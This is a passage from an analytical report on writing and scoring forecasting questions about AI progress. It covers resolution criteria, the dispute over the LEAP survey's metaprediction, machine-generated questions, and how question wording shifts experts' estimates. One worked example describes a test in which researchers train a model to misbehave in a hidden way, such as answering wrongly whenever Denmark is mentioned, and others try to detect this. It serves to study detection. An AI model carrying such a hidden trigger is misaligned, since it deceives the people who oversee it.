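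| Paid work | Whether AI can deliver a finished project | Covers only work that people can do remotely | Researchers and developers, sometimes on release day |
| Expert ratings | Social, creative and physical abilities | Five broad levels | OECD, more than a year |
| Computing power and investment | Early signs of faster or slower progress | Measures what goes in, and some series omit most spending | Epoch AI, a few months; investment data, up to a year |
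| Revenue and adoption | Whether people pay for AI and use it | Accounting methods differ, and surveys are imprecise | Companies, the press and survey teams, from weeks to a year |
| Speed-up of AI research | Whether progress is feeding on itself | Outsiders can't check the evidence | Companies and METR, with no regular schedule |

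## Writing a question that can be answered and scored

Experts rarely name an indicator in a form that anyone could score. One of the people McCaslin and colleagues interviewed suggested "major progress in interpretability" by 2027. Interpretability researchers examine what happens inside an AI model to work out how it arrives at its answers. For an indicator such as revenue, a team could choose a data series and a date. Nobody publishes an annual figure for progress in interpretability, so the team has to write a question that a stranger could settle years later without knowing what the expert had in mind.

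### One question in six drafts

If the team wants an answer by 2030, it could base its question on a test with two separate groups of researchers. One group trains a model to misbehave in a hidden way, such as giving wrong answers whenever a question mentions Denmark. The other then tries to discover the behaviour by examining the model's internal workings.

| Draft | What the writer adds | What is still wrong |
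|---|---|---|
| 1. Idea | Major progress in interpretability by 2030 | Two experts could agree on all the facts and disagree about whether the progress was major. |
| 2. Terms | Researchers discover hidden behaviours in leading AI models by examining their internal workings | One success in a hundred attempts would count, and "leading" could cover dozens of models. |
| 3. Threshold | They succeed with at least eight of ten test models, all of them versions of models in the top ten of the Epoch Capabilities Index | "By 2030" could mean the start or the end of the year. |
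| 4. Date | The results appear between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030 | A company could announce a success without showing how it got it. |
| 5. Source | NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, three large machine learning conferences, accepts the paper | The index or the conferences could close, or nobody might run the test. |
| 6. Fallback | In that case, three outside researchers decide whether existing methods would pass | The judges may not share the expert's idea of progress, but somebody can now settle the question. |

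The finished question is much longer than the idea:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030, will NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR accept a paper reporting that researchers found the hidden behaviours of at least eight of ten test models by examining only the models' internal workings? A separate group must have given each model a different hidden behaviour, and each model must be a version of one that was in the top ten of the Epoch Capabilities Index when the test began. If nobody has published such a test by the deadline, or if the index or all three conferences have closed, three interpretability researchers from outside the panel will decide by majority vote whether the methods published by then would pass it.

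Question writers can often foresee how a source might fail. For their question about FrontierMath, Murphy and colleagues named Epoch AI as the source and planned for several problems. If Epoch AI changes the problems in the benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute will try to have someone test models on the original ones. If models have seen the problems in training, the institute may adjust or reject the score. If nobody has reported a score in the year before the deadline, perhaps because models have passed 90%, the institute will settle the question with advice from at least three experts who aren't on the panel. Models have already passed 90%, so the institute may well need this last rule.

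Murphy and colleagues also gave the deadline as 1 January 2031, which avoids the ambiguity of "by 2030". Deadlines are easy to get wrong. In their published list, McCaslin and colleagues put a question about long-term training methods under 2027, although its text gives 2030 as the deadline. They put another under 2030, although it depends on a poll in 2035.

### How a question can get the wrong answer

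A false positive occurs when a question resolves as yes although the thing the expert cared about has not happened, and a false negative when it resolves as no although the thing has happened. The interpretability question could produce a false positive if researchers find planted behaviours easily because these are cruder than the faults that models develop in ordinary training. It could produce a false negative if a company has excellent methods and keeps them secret.

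In the conditional tree project, one expert suggested that AI might double the rate of economic growth by 2030. The finished question required the output of the United States or the European Union to exceed its previous annual record by 15%. It also required software and information services to make up more than 15% of US output, compared with about 3% in 2020. If AI raised growth from 2% to 4%, the expert's event would have happened, but the question would still resolve as no.

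Another expert suggested that countries might bring AI into their decisions about launching nuclear weapons. The resulting question could be answered yes in three ways. One required only that nuclear risk experts be very worried about AI and that the US government spend at least 0.1% of national output on it. Both could happen without any country connecting AI to its weapons.

A question can also resolve because of events that fit its wording but have little to do with the expert's concern. The expert behind the question about AI systems that cut people off from money or voting pictured serious harm and an inadequate response, but the finished question left out the response. It would resolve as yes if, for example, AI systems kept 1% of a country's people from a significant part of their money for a year. The writers noted that UK banks had frozen nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–20 over possible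 financial crime, or about 1.2 for every hundred residents. If banks left such decisions to fraud-detection software and the freezes lasted long enough, the question could resolve as yes even if nearly all the freezes were justified.

Irrelevant factors that could decide a question's answer can distort forecasts long before the deadline. Without the fallback in the sixth draft, the answer to the interpretability question might depend mostly on whether anyone ran a test on ten models. Good forecasters would then think about research budgets and trends, and readers would learn little about interpretability from their forecasts.

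### What "and" and "or" do to a question

For the expert who suggested major progress in interpretability, the writers listed three conditions and required any two of them:

- Tools exist that can meaningfully interpret the largest public language models, as judged by a panel of specialists or by a score the panel has set.
- A paper that claims to interpret a leading language model wins a top prize at one of the three conferences.
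- Researchers can change a large model's behaviour in a predictable way by directly altering its internal parts.

The number of conditions a question writer requires can matter as much as the conditions themselves. Suppose each condition has an independent 40% chance of being met.

| Rule | Calculation | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|
| All three (joined by "and") | 0.4³ | 6% |
| At least two | 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ | 35% |
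| At least one (joined by "or") | 1 − 0.6³ | 78% |

If the three conditions always occurred together, the chance would be 40% under every rule. Conditions on the same subject usually fall between these extremes.

According to McCaslin and colleagues, "and" suits weak signs that often appear in false alarms, because several together are stronger evidence, while "or" suits a reliable sign that would appear in only some of the relevant cases. A very high threshold and an extra "and" made the growth question too narrow, and a loose "or" made the nuclear question too broad. A writer who adds a condition with "or" should check that the condition alone would satisfy the expert.

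### Keeping the expert's meaning

In the conditional tree project, one writer took the lead on each idea and drafted several versions. Colleagues commented on them, and the person who had interviewed the expert had the final say. The writers wanted to preserve the expert's intent while making the question easy to settle. They also adjusted thresholds and dropped conditions that made the answer nearly certain. They compared the drafts on five criteria:

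- how much of the most relevant part of the expert's idea the question captured
- how efficiently it did so
- which plausible events would produce a false positive or a false negative
- how clear and practical it would be to settle
- how much mental effort it would demand from forecasters

These criteria often conflict, as they did in other attempts to capture progress in interpretability. One expert proposed that leaders of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, would say that progress had reached the 90th percentile of what they expected. The writers turned this into a poll in 2035 that would ask the organisation's leaders to compare progress with what they had expected in 2022. For another expert, they relied partly on the judgement of Chris Olah, a well-known interpretability researcher, or a panel of his choice. Such questions keep most of the expert's meaning and are easy to settle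 if the judges are still available. But forecasters have to predict the opinions of a few people, who must remember what they expected years earlier.

A checklist of observable events gives forecasters more to research, but it can leave out what an expert wanted to know. One expert described an AI disaster that would lead the United States, China and others to cooperate closely on alignment. The finished question requires an international body with a budget of at least $20 million to exist by 2050, with both countries as members and leaders who understand the risks, but it doesn't mention a disaster. That might not matter to an expert who thought only a disaster could bring about such cooperation, but an expert who wanted to know whether a disaster would bring governments together would no longer get an answer.

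McCaslin scored each alignment question twice, as the expert had phrased it and in its final form, for how much it differed from existing questions on forecasting sites. The two scores matched for only about 40% of the questions. Writing the final versions had added distinctive material about as often as it had removed it. These were one person's subjective ratings, but they suggest that the finished question often differs from the one the expert suggested. The team could send finished questions back to the expert for comment, which takes little effort and can reveal such changes before a panel spends hours on the wrong question.

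### Asking forecasters what a panel will say

When no outside source can settle a question, Murphy and colleagues ask for a metaprediction, which is usually a forecast of what their own panel will later say. This lets them score forecasts on broad questions, such as the overall pace of AI progress, and pay prizes for accuracy. If they asked only for each person's own view, there might be no agreed answer in 2030 to score it against.

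Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, gives another reason. Suppose a stubborn panellist called Bob will say progress has been rapid whatever happens. Karger would still find it useful to know what Bob expects his colleagues to say, because a group's judgement is more trustworthy than Bob's and the organisers can reward him for predicting it accurately. A reader of the later debate added that people may answer more honestly about others than about themselves.

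The drawback is that a metaprediction combines a belief about what will happen with a belief about how well the panel will recognise it. If a forecaster predicts that half the panel will call progress rapid, we can't tell from that number whether she expects a borderline case or thinks the panellists will answer more or less at random.

### The dispute over the panel's scenario question

In their first survey, Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios for AI capability at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it is an effective collaborator, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people in most fields. The organisers asked experts to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. On average, experts answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves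 49% for moderate.

The first version of the report, released on 10 November 2025, presented these figures as probabilities. It said the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. The report used this figure to support one of its five main findings, that experts expect slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do. The institute's forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, left out "most closely" and described the figures as the chance of each scenario.

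Yarrow Bouchard, a forum writer, objected four days later in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). She pointed out that choosing the best match out of three scenarios is different from saying that the chosen scenario will come true. Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, agreed within days to restore the qualification. He still defended calling the results probabilities, and said that metaprediction, though some people found it unintuitive, let the institute reward accuracy.

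Bouchard then raised the more basic problem that panellists had predicted a share of votes, which is not a probability. If an election forecaster expects Joe Biden to win 55% of the vote, Biden's chance of winning may be 70% or 90%, but it isn't 55%. She could not persuade the institute, so she passed the argument to titotal, a pseudonymous writer with a reputation for careful mathematics.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, titotal showed that the report had mixed up three questions:

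| Question | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | Main text of the report |
| How likely is the panel to choose "rapid"? | Footnotes |
| What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"? | The survey itself |

The difference can be large. Suppose an expert puts the chance of rapid progress at 25%. She expects 90% of the panel to say "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to say so if it doesn't. The best answer to the survey question depends on how the organisers score it. If they square the gap between the answer and the outcome, she should give the average of the two possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

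0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 20% = 37.5%

If the penalty is the gap between the expert's answer and the outcome, without squaring, she should give the median outcome. There is a 75% chance that the share will be 20%, so the median is 20%. The table shows the average penalty she should expect for each answer, with gaps in percentage points.

| Her answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
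|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 × 70² + 0.75 × 0² = 1,225 | 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 0 = 17.5 |
| 25% | 0.25 × 65² + 0.75 × 5² = 1,075 | 0.25 × 65 + 0.75 × 5 = 20 |
| 37.5% | 0.25 × 52.5² + 0.75 × 17.5² = 919 | 0.25 × 52.5 + 0.75 × 17.5 = 26.25 |

Readers want to know her 25%, but that isn't her best answer under either scoring rule. According to titotal, the institute scores this question by squared error, so she should answer 37.5%.

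Squared error would recover an expert's belief if she expected the panel to be unanimous and right. Bouchard imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that an Icelandic volcano has erupted. Almost all of them will agree, so she argued that someone who puts the chance of an eruption at 51% should answer 100%. That is correct for absolute error, but under squared error the best answer is 51%. The report's original wording would have been justified if experts had understood the scoring and expected the panel to be unanimous and right. Few people would expect that of a panel judging the general pace of AI progress.

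Working backwards from the published 23% shows how much depends on what an expert thinks of the panel.

| Share she expects to say "rapid" if it happens | Share if it doesn't | Chance of rapid progress that makes 23% her best answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

But titotal doubts that many panellists did any such calculation. They had just read more than three pages of scenarios, with no reminder of the question at the end, and many probably gave their own probability of rapid progress instead. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had made this mistake. If most panellists did the same, 23% may be close to what they believed, but nobody can tell which question each person answered.

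Murphy and Karger discussed the criticism with titotal, and the institute corrected the report by early December 2025. The new wording is that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The institute also changed its forum announcement, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quoted the corrected wording for both the rapid and slow scenarios in a December blog post.

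The authors still thought the question was worth asking. Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the five main findings. For example, the comparison with company leaders also rests on forecasts about jobs and the Millennium Prize Problems. His argument seems right for the report as a whole, and titotal accepts it. But titotal points out that, of all the survey's questions, this one came closest to asking whether AI will soon transform the world, so people were most likely to quote its result.

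To fix the problem, titotal suggests asking experts directly for the probability of each scenario to learn what they believe. The organisers could then add questions they can score about how experts expect the panel to answer, such as which scenario most panellists will choose, or what percentage will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since used a clearer form of metaprediction. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 that asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Because this is a definite event, the expert in the example above could answer a similar question about rapid progress with her true 25%, since she expects a majority to say "rapid" only if progress is rapid.

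Even so, the summary again simplified the result. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if that happened. The post's heading leaves out the condition and reads as though the median expert expected AGI by 2050. For someone who gave both median answers, the chance of a majority agreeing by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

### Whether the slowest scenario was too fast

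Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves, and correcting the report did not address that. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It handles well-defined assistant work of up to an hour as well as a competent human, resolves most customer complaints, and writes songs as good as a major label's. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help. Bouchard thought this was close to AGI, and put the chance of AI reaching it by the end of 2030 at well below one in a thousand. She worried that calling it "slow" would push everyone's estimates upwards. She would have made the lowest option a scenario in which progress more or less stops.

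Her most specific evidence was about the robots. The median Metaculus forecast for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032, and a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism expected robots that could do household chores in about 2035. A reliable general robot is a higher standard than a slow one that needs help, so the Metaculus forecast is weaker evidence than it looks.

Murphy replied that the slow scenario is also the "best match" for anything slower, so a person who expected no progress could still choose it. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, made the same point and thought most of the listed abilities were close to what AI could already do in 2025. He conceded that the organisers could have added an option for progress slower than all three scenarios. Murphy said more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. He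 added that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

By late 2026, AI had surpassed much of what the slow scenario describes for computer work. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon on METR's tasks was longer than the scenario's eight-hour jobs, though real freelance jobs are often less clearly specified. In the slow scenario, AI rarely solves hard problems in new ways, and scientific breakthroughs remain almost entirely human. Live Science reported that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find their proof for the Millennium Prize Problem on fluid flow. That looks more like the rapid scenario, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. None of these results involves kitchen robots, which Bouchard doubted most.

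So the slowest scenario was not too ambitious for software and mathematics. But her criticism of the design still holds, because the lowest option grouped people who expected AI to stall with people who expected a very good assistant. The report's summary made this worse by describing the slow scenario as a plateau near current levels with few improvements, though the scenario panellists read described much more progress. The scenarios also bundle abilities that can advance at different speeds. If AI in 2030 does mathematics at the rapid level but robots remain below the slow one, the panel's verdict will depend on how much weight each person gives to robots.

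### Questions written by machines

Writing good questions takes so much work that teams have begun to automate it. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), staff at the company FutureSearch describe a system that uses language models with web access. The system drafted 14,073 rough questions from 2,500 short texts, mostly news articles, and then added exact terms to each question. Other AI agents checked the questions for ambiguity, difficulty, and whether a machine could find the answer. After the system also removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about 11% of the drafts.

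In earlier trials, when the models drafted questions without web access, they invented sources and asked about events that could no longer happen, such as the 2025 launch of a space mission that the organisers had postponed to 2026.

The questions had deadlines between October and December 2025. To check their quality, an expert forecaster settled a random sample of 100 by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes each. Three needed annulling, meaning that the organisers should cancel them without scoring anyone. For two of these, the named source did not publish the necessary data, and for the third, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of all the machine-written questions need annulling, with an uncertainty range of 1% to 8%, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions. The machine-written questions were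 therefore probably at least as sound as those on Metaculus, but the two rates could be about the same.

Outside forecasters judged the questions more strictly, accepting 112 of the 149 they read (the paper prints 122, which doesn't fit its percentages). They found 25 trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 12, or 8%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. This rate is higher than the annulment rate, possibly because an ambiguous question causes trouble only if events turn out in a way its wording doesn't cover.

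Bosse and colleagues noticed a weakness in the questions. Many asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, and the answer was almost always no. Questions about AI could easily have the same problem, since companies and governments announce so many plans. Even so, more skilled forecasters did better on the set as a whole. Gemini 3 Pro, then one of the strongest models, had a better Brier score (0.134) than the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.179).

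The system also settled its own questions, with an error rate of about 5%. It was worst at identifying questions that nobody could settle, annulling only five of the 1,499 when the hand-checked sample suggests that around 50 should have been annulled. The Gemini agents tended to accept search results without checking that they came from a source the question allowed. They also had difficulty confirming that something obscure, such as a minor entry in a sanctions database, had not happened, because a lack of news coverage proves little in such cases. Newer models may do better, but a team that relies on machines to settle questions should have a person check those that depend on a database or an absence of news.

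These results come from questions with deadlines less than three months away, mostly about politics, economics and law. Nobody tested whether the answers would change a forecaster's view of a larger question. The system also didn't have to preserve an expert's meaning, so the study can't show whether a machine would have kept the disaster in the question about international cooperation.

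## How wording and answer format change the estimates

Even when a question is clear and easy to settle, experts can give very different answers if the organisers change a word or ask for the number in another form. The best evidence of this for AI comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed machine learning researchers four times since 2016 and gives different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. Large random groups should hold much the same beliefs on average, so a wide gap between their answers has to come from the questions.

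### All tasks or all occupations

In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues the year before (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The team wrote to about 20,000 people and offered $50 for taking part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, and 15% replied.

One group of 1,714 people estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible, regardless of adoption. The table gives the year by which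 the average forecast reached a 50% probability.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If an occupation is only a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second date can't be later than the first. But no individual gave both dates, so no one contradicted themselves. The two groups may also have answered different questions. Connacher Murphy, replying to Bouchard, said it was reasonable to dispute that an occupation is only its tasks. For example, someone might think a head teacher's job includes deciding which of forty tasks to do next.

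Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they list several differences between the questions. Only the version about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The group asked about full automation first gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Many named jobs in computing or science, which are close to their own. After testing the questions, Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people pictured physical work only when they read about occupations, or took "automation" to mean that employers had adopted the machines.

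The assumption about disruption can't alone explain the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recalculated the 2023 results and found that by 2110 the average forecast was 80% for tasks and 50% for occupations. For disruption alone to produce that difference, the researchers surveyed would have to see a 37% chance of a disruption bad enough to prevent automation until then, since 0.63 × 80% is about 50%. The same reasoning gives 31% for occupations by 2047, when tasks reach 50%, but the forecast for occupations did not reach even 20% until 2051. To find the cause, a survey would have to change one feature at a time, for instance by asking about all occupations without the questions about surgeons and truck drivers.

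Repeating a question with identical wording lets organisers measure how estimates change, but the size and direction of the change can depend on the wording. In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for tasks moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, while the date for occupations moved 28 years later. From 2022 to 2023 both dates moved earlier, by 13 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

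### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

The same surveys tested the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that the milestone would arrive within 10, 20 and usually 50 years. Adamczewski lists the median answers before any statistical processing:

| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
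|---|---|---|
| How many years until the chance is 50%? | 20 | 70 |
| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |
| What is the chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations)? | 50% | 10% |

People asked to name a year put an even chance of machines doing all tasks 20 years away, while those asked to give a probability put it 40 years away. After Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, the figures were 17 and 34 years respectively. The effect also appears for single jobs, such as retail sales, where the median person who gave probabilities saw an even chance by 2043, while about 85% of those who named years expected an even chance by then.

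Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, also found this effect in a separate 2019 survey of 296 researchers, where naming a year shortened timelines by 57%. When they controlled for respondents' backgrounds and survey design, answer format was the only significant predictor of timeline length.

The formats probably produce different estimates partly because they make different assumptions. Asking for the year by which a milestone has a 90% chance of being reached assumes that such a year exists, so a person who thinks the milestone may never arrive has no good answer. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, included a "never" box in their survey of 170 AI specialists and philosophers. When asked for the year with a 50% chance, 4% of respondents ticked it, compared with 16.5% when asked for the year with a 90% chance. Müller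 and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages, which made the published dates earlier than the whole group's views would justify. The curves that AI Impacts and Zhang and colleagues fitted have a similar bias, because they assume the probability eventually reaches 100%.

Asking about fixed periods of 10, 20 and 50 years also implies that 50 years is a reasonable timescale to consider. Somebody who expects the milestone in six years may feel pulled towards the middle of the list. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two formats equally.

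A third approach is to ask researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field has covered since they joined it, rather than for a date. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the answers in the 2025 journal version of the same paper. If progress continued at the same speed, the median field would reach human-level performance in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for all tasks and far from the 93 years for all occupations. This is some reason to trust the shorter date, though each researcher judged only one field, and the last part of the distance may be the hardest.

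### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The largest effect of format in this field is on estimates of the risk of human extinction. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that 912 college graduates had given a median chance of 5% for extinction by 2100 from any cause. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, it gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million, which Bouchard calculates is 750,000 times lower than the first.

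With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction corresponds to an expected 400 million deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance to about 530. A government could not sensibly use both numbers. If the second is right, extinction by 2100 is fifty times less likely than the lightning death in the example.

The test changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it can't separate their effects. The respondents were members of the public with no special knowledge of the risks. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, was surprised by the size of the gap. The employee expected a smaller gap among experts, who mostly had views on the subject already, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with odds.

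AI Impacts has a stake in this question because its own respondents gave medians of 5% or 10% for extinction or something similarly bad from AI. Its *FAQ* argues that a researcher who thought the chance was 0.0001% and wanted to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, so an answer of 5% probably means something like 5%. It adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers. The second argument is better, because the first relies on respondents rounding sensibly and the college graduates still wrote 5%.

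Nobody has shown that either of the graduates' figures is right. The gap suggests that most of them had no firm number in mind and relied on the scale they were shown. A percentage scale makes 1% look like the smallest reasonable answer, while the lightning example makes one in a million look ordinary. A team that needs small probabilities should try both formats on its own experts before ranking any indicators, because the value of information of a rare event depends on these probabilities.

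### Anchors, lists of options and unpacking

Psychologists had found the likely causes of such effects decades earlier. One is anchoring, in which people start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little, even if they know it is irrelevant. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

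A number in a forecasting question is usually relevant to the answer, which makes its influence harder to detect. Murphy and colleagues asked experts what share of work hours AI would assist with in 2030, and showed them a current level of 2%. A later estimate was 4.1%. The median forecast was 18%, and how much the lower figure affected it depends on how the experts reasoned. An expert who expected use to grow ninefold would have said 37% if shown the later estimate, while one who tried to picture a working week in 2030 might have said 18% either way.

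The panel's answer format may have limited the bias from the anchor. In an online experiment with 732 people, van Veldhuizen and Wengström (2024) found that anchors had less effect when people described a range of possible values than when they gave only an average. But people who saw an anchor first also gave narrower ranges. The panel's median 25th percentile was 9%, so the typical expert put the chance that use would more than quadruple from the level shown at three in four. Some of that confidence may have come from seeing a single exact figure, when no exact measurement existed.

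If organisers left the baseline out, each expert would guess a different one. They would do better to show the full range of estimates, or to give random halves of the panel different published figures and compare their forecasts.

A list of options can influence people even when it contains no misleading number. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a list of reasons why a car might fail to start. With the full list, people assigned 8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several causes, that share should have risen to 47%, but it rose only to 14% because people largely overlooked the causes missing from the list.

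Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed a further explanation in 2005. They argued that people begin by dividing the probability equally among the options they see, and then adjust too little towards what they believe. In five studies they found that answers were biased towards an equal split. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even specialists in decision analysis showed it.

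The research funder from the earlier examples could run into this when asking whether AI will produce most new theorems unaided by 2035. Suppose a mathematician believes the chance is 30%, and her answer gives three quarters of the weight to her belief and one quarter to an equal split. Her answer then depends on how the funder has divided up the years:

| Options she sees | Equal split gives "by 2035" | Her answer for "by 2035" |
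|---|---|---|
| By 2035; later or never | 50% | 35% |
| By 2029; 2030–31; 2032–33; 2034–35; later or never | 80% | 43% |
| By 2035; 2036–45; 2046–60; 2061–2100; later or never | 20% | 28% |

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel to divide 100% among levels of a scale of technological importance, where electricity is level 8, agriculture level 9 and the rise of humans level 10. Its staff reported that in spring 2026 experts gave these three levels 35%, 24% and 11%. The experts may have tended to spread their percentages evenly across the levels, which would inflate the top of the scale, where few people would put a computer program unprompted. But the institute used the same scale nine months earlier, so the scale is a less likely explanation for the average rising from 7.86 to 8.06 since then among experts who answered both times.

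In 1994, Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such effects, called support theory. According to this theory, people judge how likely an event is by how much evidence its description brings to mind, and a more detailed description brings more to mind. In one of their experiments, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause at 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three estimates added up to 73%. Spelling out the parts of an event is called unpacking it.

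In the AI Impacts surveys, naming a specific cause of catastrophe seems to have raised estimates of its probability. Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 researchers for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. They asked 661 others for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause it. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the median estimate was 10% for the second event and 5% for the first, and the means were 19.4% and 16.2%. The gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the medians were the same in 2022. Mentioning loss of control probably gave respondents a specific scenario to imagine.

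Unpacking may also help explain the late dates for occupations. People who have just named a job that machines will struggle with can easily think of a reason full automation hasn't happened yet.

Some rewording has no visible effect. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave some respondents a definition with one extra example, about reducing bias in AI models. Among 1,329 people, the difference in answers between the two versions was well within what chance would produce. Adding an item to a list of examples in a definition seems less likely to change answers than adding one to a list of possible outcomes.

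### Asking for a range

Most people who give a range make it too narrow. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman reported in 2004 that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. They also found that the true value fell inside the range more often when people answered separate questions about the low and high ends than when they gave the range all at once.

The IDEA protocol's four-step format is meant to reduce overconfidence by having experts give a range first and then state how confident they are in it. Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested this in 2010 with 79 specialists in public health and ecology. After the researchers adjusted the ranges to 80% confidence, 68% of the ranges contained the truth. The experts were still overconfident, but less so than in earlier studies of other formats. Two of the three experiments compared the four-step format directly with one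 that fixed the confidence level in advance, and the four-step format did moderately better.

The adjustment is needed because experts choose different levels. Suppose one expects AI to assist with between 8% and 30% of work hours, with a best estimate of 18%, and is 60% confident. To convert this to 80%, the organisers stretch each side of the range by 80 ÷ 60:

lowest = 18 − (18 − 8) × 80 ÷ 60 = 4.7%

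highest = 18 + (30 − 18) × 80 ÷ 60 = 34%

The stretching is a convention, and it may not widen the range enough. If the expert's beliefs on each side of 18% followed a bell curve, the 80% range would run from about 3% to 36%.

Fixed quantiles, such as those Murphy and colleagues ask for, avoid this step because everyone uses the same levels. Organisers can score the answers directly and later check whether half of the outcomes fell between people's 25th and 75th percentiles. The 25th percentile is also easier to think about than the 5th. But people can't say how sure they are of the range they first thought of, and the 2010 experiments did not compare this format with the four-step version.

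Organisers can also divide the possible values into bins and ask for a probability for each. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, set out to compare this format with asking for quantiles. Bins are easy to score, but they are open to the equal-split problem, in which experts tend to spread probability evenly across the bins, so the forecast depends partly on where the organisers set the boundaries.

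Overconfidence can also make experts who are all unsure appear to disagree more than they do. Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in their forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. If the experts' ranges are too narrow, the true share for uncertainty is higher and the share for disagreement is lower.

### What people mean by advanced AI

Surveys about advanced AI have used many definitions, and few people have given estimates for more than one. Except in the last row, this table shows the date by which each group saw a 50% chance of advanced AI under the definition used.

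| Who answered | Definition | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists and philosophers, 2012–13 | Does most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI researchers, 2019 | Does over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Does every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | In every mainly non-physical occupation, beats 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at up to five times the cost of a human | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
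| Forecasters who predicted AI's progress in 2025 | Better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

A person who answered all six questions should give later dates for the stricter definitions. Across these groups, the pattern is nearly the reverse. The 2026 experts gave a slightly later date than the 2023 researchers, even though their target was easier: it excluded physical work, exempted a tenth of the tasks and made a generous allowance for cost. The AI Futures Project has one of the hardest targets and the earliest date.

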